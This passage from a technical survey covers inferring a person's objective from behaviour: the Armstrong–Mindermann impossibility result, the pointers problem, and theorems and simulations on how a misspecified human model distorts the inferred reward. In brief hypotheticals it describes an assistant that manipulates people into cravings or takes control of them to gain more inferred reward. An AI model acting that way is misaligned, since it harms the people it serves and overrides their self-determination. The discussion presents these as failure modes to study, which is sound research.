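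### Why the simplest explanation does not help

A planner that leads to the stairs under every possible reward looks absurd, and an observer might hope to exclude it with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Theorems of this kind often lose their force once a preference for simplicity comes in. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in this case the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They give three "degenerate" pairs, which look like this for the person on the stairs:

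| Pair | Reward for stairs | Reward for lift | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Take the stairs, whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Negated greedy | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three produce the same behaviour but would lead an assistant to act differently. If the person wants nothing, the assistant has no reason to act. If the person's only reward is for doing what they already do, the assistant copies them, which is mimicry again. Under the negated pair, every choice the person made was the worst available, so the assistant always avoids what the person would have done.

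Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs an object. A compatible pair must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than that program. The indifferent planner ignores the reward and runs the shortest program for π. In the greedy pair, the reward function runs the program and returns 1 if the action matches its output and 0 if not, and the negated pair adds two minus signs.

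Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long and each small addition is at most 200 bits, or about 25 characters of text. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem then implies that each of the three pairs can be written in at most 1,000,800 bits.

The word "stairs" is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but a reasonable account of the person has to contain more. The person might value exercise more than time but less than an uninjured ankle, and take the stairs out of habit on days when the ankle is bad. An assistant needs these details to know when to call the lift, but they make the account longer.

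To make this argument precise, Armstrong and Mindermann define a function that gives, for each situation, how far the reward of the person's action falls short of the highest immediate reward available. This shortfall is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the same amount everywhere for the negated pair. For a reasonable pair, it varies between situations, partly because the person makes mistakes and partly because planning ahead often means giving up an immediate reward for a later one. A program for the reasonable pair can produce both the behaviour and the list of shortfalls. With the numbers above, the reasonable pair is longer than all three degenerate ones if adding the list to a program for the behaviour takes more than 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters.

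### Which steps are proved

The theorem that any reward fits any policy and the bound on regret don't depend on a definition of simplicity. The proof that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as possible does depend on the programming language, because it requires the additions to be short, as they are in any ordinary language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is exceptionally short, but to do so deliberately, the designer would already have to know the pair.

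The weakest step is the claim that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. This claim depends on the assumption about the extra 1,000 bits, which Armstrong and Mindermann support only with informal arguments. They acknowledge that the assumption would fail if there were a simple way to get from the behaviour to the list of shortfalls. There might be one, because the shortest program for a real person's behaviour could itself represent goals, beliefs and habits. A few characters might then be enough to point to the relevant parts of the program, and the reasonable pair could be as short as any other.

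The person on the stairs is a poor test of this possibility because one word is enough to reproduce everything they do. Real behaviour is much more complicated, so a program that represented goals could be much shorter than one that didn't. If Christiano is right that the brain has no clean division between goals and errors, that saving may not exist. Nobody has proved whether it does.

Even if the reasonable pair turned out to be short, a preference for simplicity would still not reliably distinguish it from its negation, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they really want and plans so badly that the two reversals cancel. The negated pair takes at most an extra minus sign or two to describe. In some programming languages the two descriptions are equally long, because a programmer can write a planner that picks the lowest number as briefly as one that picks the highest.

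Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. One proposal is to count running time as well as length, but this need not penalise the greedy pair. Its planner would ordinarily run the program for the person's behaviour once for every available action, to check that action's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the planner can read the reward's source code, it can detect this arrangement and run the program only once. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy pair and its negation. If planner and reward must be about equally complicated, an observer can meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

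These arguments are about the length and running time of programs. Machine-learning engineers discourage complicated solutions in other ways, called regularisation. Rohin Shah, who edited a series of posts on this subject, cautions in his introduction to Armstrong's account that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every kind of regularisation. He regards the proof as suggestive evidence that the other kinds would fail too.

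### Assumptions that could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs *normative assumptions* to infer a person's preferences. These assumptions distinguish between pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy. They can't come from observing the person, because the pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets the third letter of "normative" wrong, curses, blushes and looks down. Almost any onlooker would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. But cursing and blushing are behaviour too, and a planner that is indifferent to the reward can produce any behaviour. They become evidence about the reward only if the assistant assumes that people tend to show shame or regret when they fail to get what they want. The assistant must also treat shame as evidence rather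 than as something to minimise, because minimising it might mean keeping people away from anything difficult.

People could supply such assumptions, because they constantly judge their own and others' behaviour as irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to build on this agreement. A preference for simplicity then becomes useful again, because treating all displays of shame alike is simpler than interpreting each one separately.

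This also explains how people read each other's wishes every day despite the theorem. An onlooker at the spelling bee interprets the contestant's behaviour using many assumptions the two already share. An assistant could use these assumptions too, but their reliability will vary. Colleagues would probably agree that climbing four floors on a sprained ankle is a mistake, but they might disagree about whether someone who takes the stairs for exercise and arrives late for a meeting has made one.

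An assistant could also ask the person. In Christiano's problem, the lookup table already includes everything the person would say, so asking adds no information to it. The assistant needs a reason to believe the answers. If it assumes that people usually mean what they say about their own wishes, then "I should have taken the lift" is evidence that the stairs were a mistake. This assumption is much weaker than a full theory of human error, and it is usually safe in ordinary conversation. It is less safe when people don't know what they want or have reasons to hide it.

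The assistant might instead examine how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker in which Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he does have them, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Alice would call under either reward, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

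The two versions of Alice differ in how they decide. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. An observer who could read the algorithm could tell them apart, if the part labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one. Brains have no such labels, so the observer would first have to work out what each part of the brain represents.

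Even a full description of the mechanism behind an agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine its preferences. Armstrong imagines an agent whose whole algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a different button until the outsider presses the switch again. The switch might be coercive brain surgery on an agent that wants to press the first button, it might release an agent that wants to press the second button from a tiresome obligation, or it might change which button the agent enjoys pressing.

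### Limits on plausible planners

Another reply is to restrict the planners that an assistant may consider. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested requiring the planner to be quick to compute and much better than random choice at obtaining the reward, which excludes the negated greedy pair. Others in the discussion replied that people may fail such requirements in ways nobody can yet detect. For example, people's actions may have effects they don't understand that make the future worse than random actions would. An assistant that assumed people were effective would then infer that they wanted the worse future.

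Armstrong agrees that a few obvious requirements would exclude all the absurd pairs he lists. He worries about the wrong rewards that would remain, because he expects many of them to be simpler than the right one. If programmers keep adding requirements until only the right reward is left, they may end up specifying it by hand. A commenter objected that each new requirement excludes many wrong rewards at once, so a modest number of requirements might be enough. They didn't settle the question, and the theorem can't settle it because it covers only the case with no such requirements.

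Restrictions have worked in small examples. Evans and colleagues inferred both preferences and planning errors in simulations of people choosing where to eat. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these simulations allowed only six planners, none of which worked against the person's own reward. Even then, some results left more than one explanation open, such as that a person was either choosing very noisily or failing to foresee their own temptations. *Supervised Reward Inference (2025)* accepts the impossibility result and instead learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples in which the reward is known.

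How much an assistant can infer depends on which restriction it adopts. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees the person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. In one version, the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero over time. Predicting that the best action is whatever the person did last time then works well. The total reward lost by following this rule is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's regret.

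But even with this assumption, the observer can't work out how much better the best action is. Whatever method the observer uses, there is some learner for whom its total error about the size of the rewards keeps growing at a constant rate. If the person tries both routes for a month and then takes only the stairs, the observer learns that the stairs are better, but not by how much. An assistant would need to know this to decide whether a broken handrail is a good enough reason to suggest the lift.

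In the other version, the person becomes Boltzmann-rational as their estimates of the rewards converge on the true values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer in this version can recover the rewards themselves from how often the person takes each action, once a convention fixes the sum of the rewards.

Both versions assume that the person will not keep making the same mistake forever. This is reasonable for a film viewer who gets plenty of feedback, but much less so for a smoker who wants to quit.

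Christiano does think that an assistant can infer people's goals well enough in narrow domains where they behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another. He doubts that this will extend to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences spread too widely for a simple error model.

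The problem becomes harder when the assistant can influence the person it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the resulting purchases that people really like the products. The advertisements may have changed what people want or made them act against what they want, and the purchases fit both explanations.

An assistant can go wrong even if it strongly favours the correct explanation. Suppose that leaving somebody alone produces a reward of 10 under either explanation. Manipulating them into an easily satisfied craving produces 9.5 if their wants are unchanged, but 100 if the craving counts as a new want. An assistant that gives the second explanation a probability of only 1% expects an average reward of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, from manipulation, so it manipulates them. If the person is irrational,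 the assistant has a further incentive to take control, since it could get more of the person's true reward than the person would. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formal framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which might explain what is wrong with such behaviour.

### Objectives about things in the person's own picture of the world

All of this assumes that the observer can list the things a reward function might attach to, such as stairs, lifts, money or a win at poker. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) removes that assumption. Wentworth considers an ideal person who plans perfectly and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Even this person's objective is hard to recover, because it concerns *latent variables*, which are things the person infers but never observes directly, such as other people's happiness. The person also cares about the things themselves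 and not about their own estimates of them, just as people want their friends to be happy rather than to look happy.

Choices depend only on the person's estimates, so behaviour can't show what the person would have wanted had those estimates been right. It also can't reveal wishes the person never has a chance to act on, such as the hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is alive and well.

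An assistant that ignores the difference between a thing and the person's estimate of it can learn badly wrong preferences. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves in pictures of news reports. They give higher ranks to worlds where the news never covered the killings, because they don't notice them, so the AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

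Having people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures would avoid this only if they could foresee each action's effects. They often can't, and some actions may not fit into their picture of the world. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker might have had no way to describe, let alone rank.

Some of the things people care about don't exist. Wentworth uses the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose the person on the fourth floor takes the stairs to avoid disturbing a ghost in the lift. If the assistant adopts the person's beliefs about the world, it will keep the lift empty. If it uses its own beliefs, the objective no longer refers to anything, because there is no ghost. The assistant can't solve this by assigning a reward to the stairs, because the person never cared about the stairs.

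Steinhardt and Evans warned that an assistant's estimate of a person's values is sensitive to errors in the assistant's model of the person. Wentworth adds that the values are defined in terms of the person's model of the world, which may also be wrong. Because engineers can improve the assistant's model but can't choose the person's, the assistant has to infer what the person believes the world contains, then find what, if anything, corresponds to it in the real world.

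Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether the agent believes its decisions to be fair or harmful, even when the agent correctly predicts their effects. These beliefs depend on what the agent thinks would have happened otherwise, and the same behaviour can fit different beliefs about that. An assistant watching a person who tries to avoid harm would likewise be unable to tell from the person's behaviour which decisions the person believes are harmful.

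Abdel Sadek and colleagues could assume that a learner's estimates converge on the truth, but the person can't learn from any experience of the lift what to want once they stop believing in the ghost. Abram Demski, whose posts gave the pointers problem its name, replied to Wentworth that an assistant should not settle such cases with a general formula for translating one picture of the world into another. If an AI came to believe that the moon was made of blue cheese, a person who didn't trust that belief would have good reason to distrust its plans, even if it had the person's values exactly right. Demski therefore argues that an assistant has to learn a person's prior beliefs as well as their values.

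He means the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, since the ones they actually hold are often badly wrong. People have often discovered that something they cared about was not real, and then decided what to care about instead. Demski wants an assistant to learn which of these revisions people approve of. To do so, the assistant would again need to know which parts of people's behaviour to treat as mistakes.

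## Theory: how errors in the model of the person distort the inferred objective

An assistant can't infer a person's objective without assuming something about the person's mistakes, and any such assumption will be partly wrong. This would be tolerable if a slightly wrong model of the person always led to a slightly wrong objective, because better psychology would then steadily produce better assistants. Theorems on whether small errors in the model lead only to small errors in the objective give mixed results.

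### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

When a model is well specified and some technical conditions hold, an observer who picks the parameters that best predict the data will find the true ones, given enough data. This guarantee disappears when the model is misspecified. Suppose an observer fits a straight line to the curve y = x². The best line has a slope of 1 if the data cover values of x between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they cover values between 2 and 3. The curve has no single true slope, so more data from the same range won't help the observer find one.

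There is a right answer about what a person's objective is even when the model of the person is wrong, but the observer can check only the predicted actions against what the person does. Steinhardt and Evans build on an earlier argument by Steinhardt that machine learning is good at matching what people can observe but offers much less help in inferring what they can't.

Their example is a person who spends 99 days on a dull task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who decides that the person enjoys dull tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all 100, but if this observer wrongly expects the person to rest on two of the days, the right explanation will be only 98% accurate, compared with 99% for the wrong one.

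Scoring the explanations by probability gives the same result. If each one includes its observed error rate (1% for the wrong explanation and 2% for the right one), the 100 days of behaviour are about 67 times as probable under the wrong explanation. A Bayesian observer who started with even odds would end up more than 98% sure that the person enjoys dull tasks.

Longer plans make the problem worse, because the day that reveals the goal becomes a smaller part of the record. Many records omit that day. Steinhardt and Evans point out that online services mostly have short snapshots of many people, and that even a long record of one person covers only what they do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes most days but not taking the exam.

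Real behaviour is often detailed enough to hint at a person's goals. The way somebody studies, for example, may show that they are working towards an exam, so the right explanation should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this argument reasonable but reply that similar expectations have failed before. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a sequence, because the tree structure mattered only in cases too rare to affect the score. Steinhardt and Evans suggest it might help to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrate on getting those right.

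In the 99-day example, a shortcut to the goal would expose the error, because the observer with the wrong explanation would predict that the person carries on with the dull task. But some errors persist through many changes in circumstances, like the belief that a smoker who wants to quit values smoking. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that a standard IRL method would not find such a person's true values even with unlimited data from randomly varied situations. Predicting what people would choose after careful reflection might work better, but they consider turning this into a practical and safe algorithm an open problem.

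### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the model error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount by which the log-probability of the person's actions is higher under their real policy than under the model, and is zero when the two match. They also assume that the data would determine a single θ if the model were right, which sets aside the ambiguities of the previous two sections.

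Their pessimistic theorem applies to continuous actions, such as turning a dial. It shows that for any model, any set of observed actions and any level of error, however small, there is a possible person whose true θ is far from the one the learner infers. This person's policy is within that error of the model in every situation, and their most likely actions are the observed ones.

In the simplest case, somebody sets a dial between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low settings, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner sees one setting, at 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But this person's θ is near 0, and they greatly overvalue a tiny band of settings at the top of the dial, a quirk that people with a higher θ lack. In Hong and colleagues' version, the quirk multiplies the probability density in the band by a billion. If the band is narrow enough, the person will still almost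 never choose a setting within it, so their policy barely differs from the model. But each setting in the band is more likely than any single setting outside it, and the learner happened to see one of them.

Hong and colleagues state that the error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance, which is slightly too strong. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the true value is at most 0.5 away, so the squared distance is at most 0.25 out of a possible 1. Their construction still always allows an error of about a quarter of the maximum, which is very large.

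They consider such a case unlikely in practice. The quirk has to fall exactly on the actions that the learner observed, and a person with such a narrow quirk would rarely take those actions.

### When a small error stays small

Their optimistic theorem gives an upper limit:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the one on the right is over the situations the person meets. The theorem requires choice probabilities to be strongly *log-concave* in θ, which means that the graph of any action's log-probability against θ bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c.

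The reason this works is simple when data are unlimited. At the true θ, the model's predictions fall short of perfect ones by exactly the KL divergence. No θ can give better than perfect predictions, so the learner's θ can fit better than the true one by at most this amount. Log-concavity means that the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the learner's θ. The squared distance between the learner's θ and the true one is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

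Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. More generally, once raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action more attractive again.

The strength of the guarantee depends on c. Suppose θ is how much more the person likes chocolate than vanilla, and β is 1. If the person chooses chocolate half the time, an error of one percentage point in the model shifts the estimate of θ by 0.04. If they choose it 98% of the time, a one-point error, to 99%, shifts the estimate by 0.70. Nearly certain choices provide little information about how strong a preference is, so c is small for people who make them.

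The condition can also fail without any strange quirks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which θ, the unknown reward, can be anything from 0 to 10. Going up from the centre is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing the person go up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model could change which range seems more likely.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, but the constants can be very large. Suppose there are five actions, the highest reward is 3, and the model assumes a discount factor of 0.98 for a person whose real one is 0.97. Their formula limits the divergence to 500, whereas a model that gave all five actions equal probability could never have a divergence above 1.61. The theorem therefore guarantees that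 the error vanishes as the assumed discount factor approaches the real one, but not that the error is small at 0.98.

### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Experiments can measure the errors in particular cases. Hong and colleagues first simulated people on three 8-by-4 grids. A goal square gave a reward of 3, lava squares trapped anyone who entered, and a waypoint let people stop early for a reward of 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, and its model assumed that people were noisily rational, with the right discount factor and a correct idea of the risks.

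Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer. Others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value rose gradually and less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The size of the bias predicted this error less well. In one grid, misjudging the risk changed behaviour more than in the others, and the reward error there also grew fastest.

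The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the player's actions. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. Small divergences were again accompanied by small errors in the inferred reward.

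Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players failed to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that treated them as experts would tend to infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers gave the learner models that blended near-optimal play with the imitated human play in different proportions. The more human play a model contained, the more accurate the inferred position was, and none of the slightly wrong models produced a large error.

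This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The unknown reward was a single number, and every model blended near-optimal play with the correct model of behaviour. Someone trying to improve a model of human behaviour doesn't have the correct one to blend in, and may correct one bias while introducing another. The imitated policy also pooled all 10 players, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for any one of them. In simulations by Chan and colleagues in 2021, reward errors also shrank as the model improved, although the errors could be large.

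### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which differences between the person and the model leave the learner's conclusions intact. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while their looser one requires only that the two rewards agree on which policies are best. They assume unlimited data and test three common models of the person. One of these is *maximum causal entropy*, the model used for the two rooms, which gives the person a bonus for keeping choices varied.

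| Model of the person | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on the bonus | A wrong weight, and others with no simple description |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The second entry for the Boltzmann-rational model covers a much wider range of errors. Suppose a person is careful at work and careless at home, but the learner assumes the same β everywhere. As long as the person takes the best action most often in both places, the learner will still find the best policy, though it may misjudge how much worse the alternatives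 are. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes most days doesn't meet this condition, because their most frequent action is the wrong one.

A person who fits the maximum causal entropy model can also take a worse action more often than a better one. In Skalse's example, a traveller chooses between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who knows they might miss a connection may prefer the direct train, even though a perfect traveller would take the faster route. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality could infer that this person likes direct trains for their own sake.

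None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the looser standard. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that if these were nearly right, the inferred reward would lead to nearly the right policies, but left the question for later work. A year later, they proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this is not guaranteed.

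This result uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the error, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Any error in the assumed transitions has the same effect.

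In the two-room example, the person's discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the observer assumes 0.95. The person's behaviour then perfectly fits a reward function that gives 0.97 for "stay", 95 for "left" and −100 for "return". With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain of 95 and the later loss of 100 cancel. With the correct factor of 0.9, the loss counts as only 90, so each round trip through the door brings a net gain of 5, which is more than staying earns. An assistant that combined this reward function with the correct discount factor would walk back and forth forever, earning a true reward of 0 instead of 10. The result could be just as bad if the observer had assumed 0.901, though the rewards in the inferred function would have to be larger.

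An assistant that kept the wrong discount factor for its own planning would still stay in room A, because the error in the discount factor and the error in the inferred reward cancel. More generally, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the best action most often. If an assistant infers any reward that fits this behaviour and plans with the assumptions it used for the inference, it will choose the same action in the same environment. The errors can stop cancelling when someone corrects the discount factor without estimating the reward again, or moves the assistant to a different environment.

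Errors about transitions work in a similar way. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, but the observer thinks the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of the first. If the rewards are 100 for the first place and −100 for the second, the true average is 0, but the observer calculates 2. With larger rewards, the gap can be arbitrarily large.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy, which might come from a slightly wrong model or too little data. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, they can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards will be below 1, the maximum. Suppose somebody values coffee 0.01 more than tea. With β at 1, they choose coffee 50.25% of the time. If they valued tea 0.01 more, they would choose coffee 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to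 confuse the two preferences.

Ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour, even when the part that influences choices is tiny. But this distance also makes some errors look worse than they are. It rescales rewards before comparing them, so reversing a preference of 0.01 counts as much as reversing a preference of 10. If an assistant brings tea to the person who barely prefers coffee, the person loses only 0.01.

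### Why the two sets of results do not conflict

Part of the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic results comes from how each paper measures error. By Hong and colleagues' measure, a reward function may be far from the same function multiplied by 100, although both lead to the same best decisions, while a very weak preference is close to its exact opposite. Skalse and Abate criticise the measure for both reasons. Hong and colleagues chose it to avoid assuming anything about where an assistant would use the reward, and they point out that in some environments even a small difference between rewards can lead to a large loss.

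The papers also differ in which rewards they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that the right model would identify a single θ, and their experiments search for one number within a fixed range. Skalse and Abate's results cover every possible reward function, so one bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. When they say a model doesn't tolerate an error, they mean the inferred reward could be badly wrong, not that it usually will be.

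The two-room example can give either result. Suppose the observer knows that "left" and "return" are both worth 0, so the only unknown is the value of "stay", which is really 1. Each of these mistakes then has a small effect:

| The observer's mistake | Inferred value of "stay" |
|---|---|
| Assumes a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Thinks that the door jams one time in 20, when it never does | 1.03 |
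| Assumes Boltzmann rationality instead of maximum causal entropy | 1.06 |

If the observer doesn't know the values of "left" and "return", the same mistake about the discount factor doesn't rule out the reward of 95 for going through the door. The observer's model of the person is equally wrong in both cases, which differ only in how much the observer knows about the reward before looking at the behaviour.

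Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the learner can rule out some reward functions. In the extreme case where the learner knows that only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are best.

Two papers from 2026 prove reassuring results of this kind, and both limit the size of the reward parameters. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* covers learners that have an approximate model of their environment and can't observe all of it. With suitable settings, the upper limit on the resulting bias in the reward shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs, so halving the limit requires cutting that error to a quarter. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a person who acts on a reward slightly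 different from the true one. Apart from error due to limited data, the inferred reward works as well in new environments as the one the person acted on.

The optimistic results are most useful for an assistant in narrow tasks, such as finding where a pilot is trying to land, where the designers already know the form of the reward. In broader tasks, the designers must also decide which rewards to exclude, and they might exclude the true one. The observer of the two rooms did this by assuming that the person cared only about which room they were in.

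## Simulated people whose objective is known

Theorems show what can go wrong when an assistant infers an objective, but not how often it does in practice. To measure that, researchers need to know people's true reward functions, and they can't look up a real person's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) considers asking volunteers for their reward functions along with examples of their behaviour. Researchers would then have to interpret the answers using their own assumptions about how people err when they act and when they describe their wishes. If those assumptions were wrong, an inference method could score well by making the same mistakes. Researchers also can't choose which biases volunteers have, because real people have a mixture of them, including some that psychologists have yet to discover.

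Simulation avoids both problems. Researchers choose a reward function, write a planner with a particular flaw and let the resulting program act. They give the learning method only the actions, then compare the reward function it infers with the one they chose, as Hong and colleagues did with their lava grids.

### Alice and the deadline

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to earn a reward by doing a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 and later brings a reward, R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. The observer knows how much the work lowers her utility and has to infer R.

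A fully rational person would do this task on the first day or never. Somebody who discounts hyperbolically may keep putting it off. Suppose R is 2.5 and arrives the day after the work, anything t days away is weighted by 1 / (1 + t), and the penalty is small enough to ignore. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. Alice therefore waits, and the next day the same comparison leads her to wait again. On the last day the only alternative is to get nothing, so she works.

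Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers. One assumed that Alice chose optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days, this observer was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the work it required. When she then did the task, the observer's average estimate of R jumped back to about its value before the first day. Someone choosing optimally would not have started so late, so the observer attributed all her behaviour to noise, and very noisy behaviour reveals little about what a person wants.

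The other observer allowed that Alice might discount hyperbolically, and inferred how strongly she did so along with R and the noise. This observer never became confident that she didn't care about the task. The difference matters most before the deadline, when an assistant using the first observer's estimate might stop reminding her.

### Doughnuts on the way to the cafe

Evans and colleagues applied the same kind of discounting to people choosing where to eat. A *naive* discounter expects to stick to today's plan, while a *sophisticated* one foresees giving in to temptation. In their example, both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a doughnut shop. The naive discounter takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. The sophisticated discounter takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop.

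From the naive walker's route alone, their method inferred that, unless the person chose very noisily, the cafe was worth more to them than the doughnuts, because otherwise they would not have set out for it. But the cafe couldn't be worth so much more that the doughnuts didn't tempt them.

They then applied the method to three outings by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the long route. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Their own model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, and this probability rose as they made high noise less likely in the prior.

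Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgments, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. Of 50 people who saw the three outings, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split.

Another experiment gave clearer support. Its 120 participants had seen the walker go to the cafe on two earlier outings, and they gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation on the direct route or avoided it on the long one. People who had not seen those outings, and did not know how much the walker knew, more often mentioned false beliefs, such as thinking that the noodle shop was open. Human judges can be wrong too, and Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard.

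### Eight biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues scored their inferences against known rewards. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfect planner values each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The sum runs over the states s′ that an action may lead to. Each of those states contributes its probability, P, multiplied by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of being there. The value of s is the total for the best action. Chan and colleagues produced eight biases by changing one part of the equation at a time:

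| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Replace it with an average that favours better actions | Noisy choice |
| Probabilities | Exaggerate or flatten the differences between them | Misjudged control over events |
| Probabilities | Raise those of good outcomes, or of bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Shrink large gains and losses, and weight losses separately | Loss aversion |
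| Sum of present and future reward | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor | Lower it | Short-sightedness |
| Number of steps considered | Stop after a fixed number | Short planning horizon |
| Shape of discounting | Make it hyperbolic | Time inconsistency |

They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carried a reward with four possible values, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 actions at a time and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any errors came from the model of the person and the limited data.

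The score was the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward. An observer who spreads belief evenly over 64 candidates has a log loss of 4.16, so a higher score is worse than learning nothing.

Observers who treated biased people as noisily rational sometimes did worse than this. Chan and colleagues illustrate why with a short-sighted person on a grid, who walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as large as the distant one. Part of the error may come from the fixed noise level. These observers always assumed a β of 10, so they could not attribute strange behaviour to extra noise, whereas Alice's first observer could.

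Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than those who assumed noisy rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. This suggests that approximate models of psychology can help if the observer knows roughly which bias is at work.

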